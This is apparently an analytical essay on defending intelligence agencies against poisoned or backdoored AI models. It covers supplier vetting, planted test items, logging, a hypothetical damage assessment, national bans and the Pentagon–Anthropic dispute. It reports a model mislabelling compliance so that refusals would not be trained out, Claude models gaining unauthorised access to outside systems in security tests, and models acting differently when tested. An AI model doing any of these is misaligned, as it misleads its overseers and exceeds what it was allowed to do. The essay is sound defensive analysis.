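Officers can vet a supplier by looking into its owners, senior staff, contractors and sources of training data. Baker expected adversaries to plant insiders in AI companies and to hire experts through front companies. Drake adds that a foreign state can invest in a young company through a venture capital fund, then use its position to obtain confidential information or a seat on the board.

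Vetting should also cover people who never work with a model. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the room where the FBI says an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device often hosted confidential meetings, including some about work for governments. The case is unresolved.

Background checks can find a hidden owner or an employee with unexplained debts. They miss poisoned web text, which needs no insider, and people a foreign service recruits after the check. Hanssen and Ames both had security clearances while they spied. Checks also take months and can exclude good suppliers. Drake points out that an adversary could exploit the rules by making a small public investment in a company so that the Pentagon drops it.

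Investigating thousands of data labellers, some of them working for subcontractors abroad, would seldom be practical. A developer can instead reduce what one dishonest labeller can do. Suppose a foreign service controls 1% of the labellers. If one person labels each example, the service can corrupt 1% of the labels. If three randomly chosen people label each example and the majority wins, the service needs at least two of the three:

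3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

This assumes that the honest labellers agree on the right answer and that the service does not control how work is assigned. It also triples the cost of labelling.

Vetting a model once is not enough, because a vendor's update can change its behaviour. Graves compares rechecking a model to the periodic reinvestigation of people with security clearances. She would also recheck a model when laboratories discover new ways for models to fail, or when the agency starts using it for a different purpose.

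Officers can do a simple recheck of an updated model by running several hundred saved prompts through it and reading the answers that differ in substance from the old version's. This can catch a new bias on any subject the prompts cover, but it will miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the prompts and any flaw the old version already had. The agency also has to keep using the old version, with its known security flaws, until the recheck is complete. A short test for every update and a longer one once or twice a year would limit the delay.

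### Planting test items in ordinary work

Officers can test a model they cannot inspect by putting items with a known right answer into its ordinary work. For a summarising tool, an item might be a report that any competent summary should mention. Officers have long looked for leaks in a similar way, by giving each suspect a slightly different version of a document and waiting to see which version reaches the enemy.

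Suppose a tampered tool leaves out 30% of reports on one subject. If officers plant ten reports on that subject, the chance that the tool leaves out at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

But a sound tool that omits 5% of important reports on every subject still has a 40% chance of omitting at least one of the ten. Officers therefore need comparison items on subjects that no adversary is likely to care about. A tool that omits far more of the sensitive items than of the comparison items deserves investigation.

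Officers can use planted items to detect a lasting bias against a subject, whatever caused it. This method misses biases on subjects they did not think to test, and backdoors triggered only by a name that does not appear in the items. The items also have to look ordinary, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

The greatest risk is misleading the agency's own analysts. A fictional report about a submarine could end up in a real assessment. Officers can instead reuse old, genuine reports whose importance is already known, although an analyst might mistake an old report for a new one. Either way, someone has to keep a secret register of the reports and remove each one before an analyst relies on it.

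### Comparing the tool with another model

The agency can give the same original reports to a model from a different developer and compare the two summaries. If one summary includes a fact that the other omits, an analyst has a reason to open the original. This comparison can reveal tampering that affects only one developer. It will miss errors that both models learned from the same public text, and false reports that both summarise accurately.

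Comparing the summaries of two models also gives analysts a lot more to read. If a tool summarises 1,500 reports a week and two sound models differ on something important in 4% of them, analysts will have 60 disagreements to check every week. The agency could limit the comparison to the subjects that an adversary would most want to distort.

Using a model to judge the disagreements would save time, but that model may be unreliable too. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its operator. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. With the same transcripts, the rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt said that "compliant"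 labels would be used to discourage the behaviour.

Four models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1.1% to 14.4% of cases under the first prompt. The researchers chose refusals by a Claude model on matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other models might judge less accurately on other subjects. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, though the model often gave no usable label. An agency that uses a model as a judge should therefore choose one from a different developer, define the labels tightly and leave out any mention of what will happen to the model under review.

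### Keeping logs

For each summary a model writes, a useful log would record the model's version and instructions, the documents the system fetched, the ones it passed over, the text the model wrote and the finished reports that used it. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of letting it use a person's login. Appgate sells security products, but the advice is sensible because an investigator may otherwise be unable to tell the agent's actions from the person's.

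Logs are rarely enough to catch a problem, because somebody has to know what to search for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The search missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January.

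Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Even with full access to its own records, the company had taken about seven months to find the January incident and 72 days to find the false police tip. An agency looking for softened summaries would have a harder search, because a missing sentence leaves no web address to scan for.

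Detailed logs are also expensive to store and to protect from spies, but an agency will need them after a compromise.

### Learning about foreign plans

Baker argues that counterintelligence has to be proactive as well as protective, including by recruiting sources inside hostile services. Hanssen's case shows why, since a Russian source provided evidence that years of monitoring inside the FBI had not produced.

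A source could be even more useful against a backdoor. Testers would have almost no chance of guessing a trigger several words long, but if a source supplied the phrase, they could check it in seconds. A source might also report that a service has recruited someone at a vendor or is testing articles on a particular commercial model. Of the methods here, only a source could expose a cryptographic backdoor that no practical inspection would find.

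Recruiting such a source can take years and may endanger the person's life. Many operations will have no source near them. A source can also lie or repeat a false rumour. Officers should therefore treat a source's report as a reason to test the model and, where possible, ask for a detail they can check, such as the trigger.

### A constructed case: six months of softened summaries

In a hypothetical case, an agency uses a commercial model to summarise 1,500 reports a week about a hostile country. To test it, officers plant 40 old reports about shipments of a chemical used in missile fuel and 40 on other subjects of similar importance. The model omits or softens 12 of the chemical reports and two of the others. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 such tests. Saved outputs show that the problem began six months earlier, after a vendor's update. The agency had rechecked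 the model at the time, but none of its saved test prompts mentioned the chemical.

The officers first stop using the tool for reports on the chemical and send the originals directly to analysts. They also save the tool's instructions, the logs, the document database and, if they have its files, the current model, because another update could erase the evidence. Acting quickly matters more here than being certain. When Anthropic found transcripts in July 2026 suggesting that its models might have reached the internet during security tests, it stopped all such tests the same day.

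The officers next try to locate the fault. They run the same reports through the old version, which summarises them properly, and then through the new version without any retrieved documents, which still softens them. This rules out planted documents and points to the update. They also check the agency's own instructions, in case a colleague had innocently told the tool to be brief about commercial shipping, but nobody had. The vendor's records show that a contractor supplied new sample dialogues for the update, and that some of them treated chemical shipments as routine trade. The contractor may have wanted shorter summaries, or somebody may have paid one of its employees.

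The agency now has to choose between removing the tool and leaving it in place to watch a possible adversary. Removing it protects every reader at once, but could warn whoever was responsible. Leaving it might give investigators time to look into the contractor. If a foreign service is involved, its next move could also reveal what else it wants to hide.

Watching a hostile intelligence service is worthwhile only if it is still doing something the agency can observe. A service that had planted articles might publish more, and its choice of subjects would be informative. But if corrupted examples have already altered the tool, the service may have nothing left to do. It probably cannot see the tool's summaries on a classified network either, so the agency probably cannot use them to feed it false information. Meanwhile, any analyst who does not know the tool is corrupted could make a bad judgement.

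As a compromise, the officers quietly return to the old version, tell only the analysts who cover missiles, and give investigators 30 days to examine the contractor. The vendor's head of security knows about the inquiry, but the team that manages the contractor does not. If the agency could not protect its readers this way, it should remove the tool, because a possible lead would not justify more false summaries.

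Repairing the tool does not correct the reports it has already influenced. Graves points out that a company can patch a model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate or reopen a judgement shared with an ally. The agency therefore has to assess the damage. It starts with a list of everything the tool summarised, then narrows it.

| What officers are counting | Number | How they find it |
|---|---|---|
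| Reports summarised in 26 weeks | 39,000 | The tool's log |
| Reports that mention the chemical | 780 | A keyword search of the originals |
| Summaries that omit or soften it | 234 | Reading each summary beside its original |
| Finished reports that used those summaries | 61 | The log and the reports' citations |
| Finished reports whose judgements might change | 14 | Review by missile specialists |

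At ten minutes each, checking 780 summaries takes 130 hours, while checking all 39,000 would take 6,500. The officers also read a random sample of 300 summaries on other subjects and find no similar problem. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier, up to 1% of the remaining 38,220, or about 380 summaries, could still be affected. The officers extend the search to related chemicals and to the companies that ship them.

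About 39 of the 234 bad summaries would probably have occurred anyway, since the old version also missed 5% of reports. The officers can't tell which ones, and must correct all 234. They also look for events that no analyst reported. In three of the 26 weeks, the originals described unusually large shipments, but no analyst wrote about them because the summaries barely mentioned them. A search that started from finished reports would have missed these omissions.

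Analysts who have not read the 14 doubtful judgements then write new ones from the original reports. This reduces the influence of the old conclusions, but knowing that someone may have hidden the shipments could lead the analysts to overcorrect and exaggerate the shipments' importance. Nine judgements stay the same because satellite images had already supported them. Four become less certain, and one changes from saying that missile production was flat to saying that it was growing.

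The agency sends a correction to everyone who received the five changed reports, including an allied service, and asks what they did with the information. One office had used the reversed judgement to postpone the inspection of a ship. The agency also removes the old reports from the tool's database so that the tool does not retrieve them as evidence. The agency repairs most of the damage even though investigators never establish whether the contractor's examples were deliberate.

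### Whether testing and cybersecurity are enough

A sceptic could say that government staff are already responsible for most of this. The NSA has a centre for AI security, the Pentagon's chief AI office tests systems, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidance on AI risks. Security staff keep logs and restrict access, and engineers test new versions of software.

The objection is right about much of the routine work, since counterintelligence officers have no special skill in storing logs or running saved prompts, and a separate office that repeated these tasks would waste money. Graves replies that the existing specialists ask different questions. Testers check whether a system performs as specified, and security staff check whether someone has broken in. Neither group necessarily asks whether a foreign service is exploiting a system that has passed its tests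 and has not been breached.

Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* describes late-2026 reports of a break-in to an unclassified CIA system for analysing open-source intelligence, one of several suspected Chinese intrusions into US agencies' systems. China denies involvement. A US official said that no classified information was involved and that the issue had been resolved. That answers the usual question of what the intruders could have read, but a counterintelligence officer would also ask whether they had changed any documents or the answers that analysts received.

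Vendors' safety reports leave a similar gap. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assesses the danger that the company's models might commit sabotage on their own, but explicitly excludes threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central part. That limit is reasonable for a safety report, but it leaves out the threat from hostile intelligence services, which concerns an intelligence agency most.

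Only a fairly narrow part of the work needs counterintelligence officers. They can tell testers which subjects an adversary cares about, recruit sources abroad, decide whether to leave an operation running, and judge what a compromise has damaged. One or two officers on an existing test team could do much of this. The case for them is theoretical, since Graves's essay describes a job that an agency might create and gives no example of such an officer finding something that testers had missed.

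### Angleton's mole hunt

The more serious objection is that suspicion without proof can do great harm. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had been friends with Philby in Washington. After Philby's betrayal, Angleton became convinced that Moscow also had an agent inside the CIA. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, encouraged this belief and warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit his claims.

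Another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of Golitsyn's story. The CIA imprisoned him without trial for about three years before it accepted that he was genuine. Angleton's search never found the mole and damaged the careers of several loyal officers. Congress later authorised compensation for some of them.

Golitsyn's warning made the theory almost impossible to disprove, because any evidence against it could be part of the deception. Officers can reason the same way about opaque models. A clean test can mean that an attacker has hidden a backdoor well, so an officer who is already convinced there is one can always find grounds for suspicion. One safeguard is to write down before an inquiry begins which results would end it, and to have someone outside the inquiry decide whether it has produced them.

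Officers can also act sooner against a model than against a person, because the agency can test a copy of the model and restore the original if the suspicion proves wrong, which it cannot do with someone's career. Suspending a model is still expensive and interrupts useful work, and a foreign service could exploit an agency that suspends models too readily. Since most models that a detector flags are likely to be clean, a flag should never be enough to accuse an engineer at the vendor. Investigators need separate evidence about the person, such as unexplained payments or an unauthorised change to a file, and a foreign passport is not such evidence.

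Too little suspicion can also do harm. The CIA was slow to suspect Ames, and a common explanation is that its officers did not want to repeat Angleton's mole hunt. Ames began spying in 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

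## What do governments require before an agency uses such a system?

Governments regulate what they can check, such as who supplied the model, where its data came from and how it behaves in ordinary tests. They cannot require a vendor to prove that a model has no backdoor, because no known test could prove this.

In the United States, the requirements depend largely on whether the model runs on a national security system, because many of the rules for ordinary agencies do not apply to such systems. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites examples including computers used for intelligence activities or for commanding military forces, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Systems that handle classified information also qualify.

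| Measure | Main threat it addresses | Does it bind classified systems? |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget office memoranda, 2025 | Ordinary faults; vendors training on agency data | No |
| Security provisions of the US defence act for 2026 | Poisoning, tampering, prompt injection, model theft | Yes, in the Pentagon |
| The same act's ban on DeepSeek and some other foreign AI | Corruption by, or leaks to, a hostile state's suppliers | Yes, in the Pentagon |
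| Allied data security guidance, 2025 | Poisoned or substituted data | No, it is advice |
| US supply chain exclusion laws | Sabotage or manipulation by a supplier | Yes |
| Britain's AI security code, 2025 | Poisoning, tampering, prompt injection | No, it is voluntary |

### American rules on use and purchasing

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued two memoranda in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep it under human oversight. AI is high-impact if agencies rely on it for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests should catch a benefits tool that misreads ordinary claims, but they would probably miss one with a backdoor triggered by a single name.

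The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It requires agencies to write contracts that bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. This reduces the risk that a model sold to others will memorise an agency's documents. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. A framework issued with it prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessments and testing for others. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of actions taken under it, but he did not revoke the memorandum by name. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the memorandum still applies, because presidents can issue later national security directives in secret.

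The Pentagon's policy has since moved towards fewer restrictions. In January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. That term covers how the department may use a model, but it gives no protection if a foreign intelligence service has tampered with the model.

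Congress addressed the attacks more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide AI security policy covering model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and supply chain attacks. It also ordered a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the department, including measures against insider threats and poisoned data. The protection this gives depends on what officials require in contracts and whether anyone checks that companies comply.

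The NSA created its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023 to advise the owners of national security systems and defence contractors. In the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress directed the center to develop guidance on defending against techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information from them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates counterintelligence strategy and warns companies about foreign spying. An agency buying a model needs expertise in both AI security and counterintelligence, but neither center approves the purchase.

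Anthropic's experience with Claude is one example of what a vendor goes through. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before operational use by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models.

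These checks cover the company, the cloud service and the model's ordinary behaviour, but they could still miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### What a hash can and cannot prove

In May 2025 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies warn about deliberately poisoned data, data drift and weaknesses in the data supply chain. Drift occurs without an attack, when the data a system encounters gradually stops resembling its training data. An attacker who added false data slowly enough could make poisoning look like drift.

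The agencies recommend recording the provenance of data, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and processing data on computers with tight access controls and protected areas for sensitive work. They also recommend encryption, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Under the common SHA-256 standard it is 256 bits long, and changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits. The chance that an altered file would happen to keep the same hash is about

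2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷

and nobody knows a practical way to construct one that does. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The vendor signs the hash *H*(*m*) of a file *m* with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature *s*:

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*) = valid or invalid

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone first calculated its hash, but not that the file was clean at the time. Suppose the agency in the shipyard example collects 10,000 foreign articles on Monday, including the four planted ones about ferries, and calculates a hash of the collection. If the hash is the same on Friday, nobody has altered the collection, and it still contains the four false articles.

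A hash check will not detect a backdoor that a model acquired in training, because the vendor's official hash will match the compromised model. A signature does not help if a vendor employee can get a corrupted file signed. The malicious SolarWinds updates of 2020 carried the company's genuine digital signature.

An agency that downloads an open-weight model can easily and reliably detect an altered copy by comparing its hash with the correct one. The correct hash has to come from somewhere other than the download site, because an attacker who replaces the file there can also replace the hash printed beside it.

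Provenance records can help with data that was false from the start. If the agency later learns that a foreign service runs the ferry websites, it can find everything it collected from them. A more complete record would include hashes of the training data, the code, the random numbers and the weights after each stage of training. An auditor could then repeat one stage and compare the results, which might expose even a dishonest trainer. Small differences between computer chips can change the weights slightly, though, so repeating a stage honestly may not produce an identical hash.

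The guidance is not binding, even on classified systems. But a 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA power to issue binding cybersecurity directives for national security systems, so the NSA could make some of these controls mandatory for those systems.

### Which Chinese models governments ban

Most early bans concerned DeepSeek, which became popular worldwide in January 2025. At the end of that month, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use it, partly because their data could end up in China. The premier announced a full ban for public bodies a few days later. In February, Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. Its home affairs minister said the decision was based on the risk, not the company's nationality.

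Other governments acted through different authorities. Italy's privacy regulator restricted DeepSeek's handling of Italians' data, which affected the public as well as officials. Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek, and the country's privacy regulator suspended new downloads for about two months. The Czech government banned the company's products in public administration that July.

Texas and other US states banned DeepSeek from government devices before Congress acted. The defence act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI and certain other AI linked to China and other hostile states. It also restricted contractors' use of such AI on defence contracts, but allowed waivers. After testing Chinese coding models, Booz Allen called for a wider ban.

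A ban on an app or web service mainly prevents leaks, because it stops officials from sending government information to a foreign company's computers. An agency can also prevent those leaks by running a model's open weights on its own machines, but any backdoor or political bias in the weights would remain. A rule against DeepSeek's web service may therefore not cover a contractor who runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

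### Excluding by origin or testing each model

Excluding models by origin takes little effort and does not require anyone to find a backdoor. Supporters can also cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company might be unable to refuse a request to alter a model, and a clean test of the current version would not show what the company would do to the next one.

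But an exclusion does not stop anyone from poisoning the web text that American companies use, recruiting an employee at one of those companies, or planting articles for an American model to retrieve. It can also rule out a good product, since the model with the fewest vulnerabilities in Booz Allen's own test was Chinese.

The choice depends on how good the tests are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of models from a hostile state have a backdoor, compared with 0.5% of others, and that a detector flags 5% of clean models. If it catches half of the backdoors, the chance that a model from the hostile state has one despite a clean result is

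(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2.7%

This is still five times the 0.5% risk of an untested model from elsewhere. If the detector caught 95% of backdoors, the risk would fall to about 0.3%, below that of the untested model. Current detectors are not that good at finding subtle backdoors in large models, which favours exclusion for the most sensitive work. Testing may be enough for a tool that drafts public notices, because the stakes are lower.

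Derived models complicate any rule based on origin. An American contractor might download Alibaba's Qwen, fine-tune it on military manuals and sell it under a new name. The contractor is American, but the original training took place in China, and fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. An agency with both sets of weights can look for shared ancestry by measuring the relative distance between them:

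distance = ‖*W*₁ − *W*₂‖ ÷ ‖*W*₂‖

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a small distance between two models' weights suggests that one comes from the other. A seller could disguise a model's origin by reordering its internal parts. The test also fails on a model distilled from Qwen's answers, because its weights can start from different random numbers.

A sensible rule would require vendors to disclose every base model they used and any other model whose outputs they used in training, with penalties for false answers. Agencies could then bar models with certain origins from classified work and test all the rest, including those developed entirely in their own country.

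### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The hardest recent dispute over supplier control involved an American company, Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply chain risk under two different laws in March 2026.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act, the risk is that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. An agency using the 2018 act must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

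The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. According to the Northern District of California, Hegseth threatened on February 24 to designate the company a risk unless it agreed within three days. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could treat Anthropic as essential and compel it to supply Claude.

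Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic answered that it had no access to deployed copies of Claude and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The weights do not change on their own, and the company cannot update them remotely. Updating the model means replacing it with a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government did not rebut this evidence and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

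Anthropic presented good evidence against a remote off switch, but a backdoor planted in training needs no later access by the vendor. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the government had not explained why its tests would miss hidden biases. One explanation, from the technical research, is that testers are unlikely to guess a secret trigger. But that problem applies to every vendor, and the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had planted anything.

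On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company did not meet the definition in § 3252, that the designation was arbitrary, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and that officials were discussing whether to use its newer Mythos model in sensitive work.

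The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority relied mainly on the restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, which had stopped Claude from performing some tasks for government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The judges also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

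ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. The majority held that under the 2018 act the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

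Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying at the hearing in May that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", which is a practical reason to look beyond the current model. The Pentagon can keep a version it trusts, but it will eventually want a better one, and the vendor will have had complete control over how the new version was trained.

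Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, because the phrase follows references to sabotage and malice. She warned that a broader reading could let the government exclude any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. The article adds that the ruling could reach ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who does not pay.

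The majority's reading helps counterintelligence because it lets an agency exclude the supplier of an opaque model that behaves suspiciously without proving a motive. The agency may never learn whether a foreign service caused the behaviour. But a restriction that the vendor has announced is much less dangerous than a hidden one, because the agency can test for it and plan around it. If officials use the same label for announced and hidden restrictions, contractors will find it harder to tell a warning about espionage from a dispute over contract terms.

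Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's concern on different grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor of essential military software creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another vendor. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do that but objected to the broader penalties.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is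 Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

The designation under the 2018 act stands for now. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. National Law Review notes that contractors still cannot be sure whether the ban covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost, quotes a CNBC interview in which Michael said on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

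### Britain's approach

Britain published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, developed with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. The code applies equally to British, American and Chinese models, unlike a ban on one company's products.

Several of its provisions address problems described in earlier sections. Developers should record where and when they obtained public training data, which would help an investigator trace poisoned web pages. They should publish hashes of model components so that customers can detect substitutions. An organisation that chooses a poorly documented model should be able to justify the choice. Developers should also treat a major update as a new model and test it again. In the hypothetical case, retesting might have caught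 the softened chemical reports if the test prompts had covered the subject.

The code became the basis for a European technical standard, so a purchaser can make its requirements binding on a vendor by writing them into a contract. Without such a contract, the vendor can ignore them. The record-keeping provisions would also be of little use against a vendor whose own staff falsified the records.

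Britain deals with dangerous suppliers under a separate law, the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. Public bodies can exclude a supplier that threatens national security, and ministers can put one on a debarment list after an investigation. The supplier can challenge a listing in court. The Act does not cover contracts for intelligence activities, so Britain's intelligence agencies do not have to follow these procedures when they buy a model for secret work.

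The Ministry of Defence published its own directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is mandatory within the ministry, including for classified projects, and requires teams to manage an AI system's risks throughout its life and to name people responsible for it. A team that follows the directive will know who must act if a model starts behaving strangely, but will still need another way to find out whether a foreign service is the cause.
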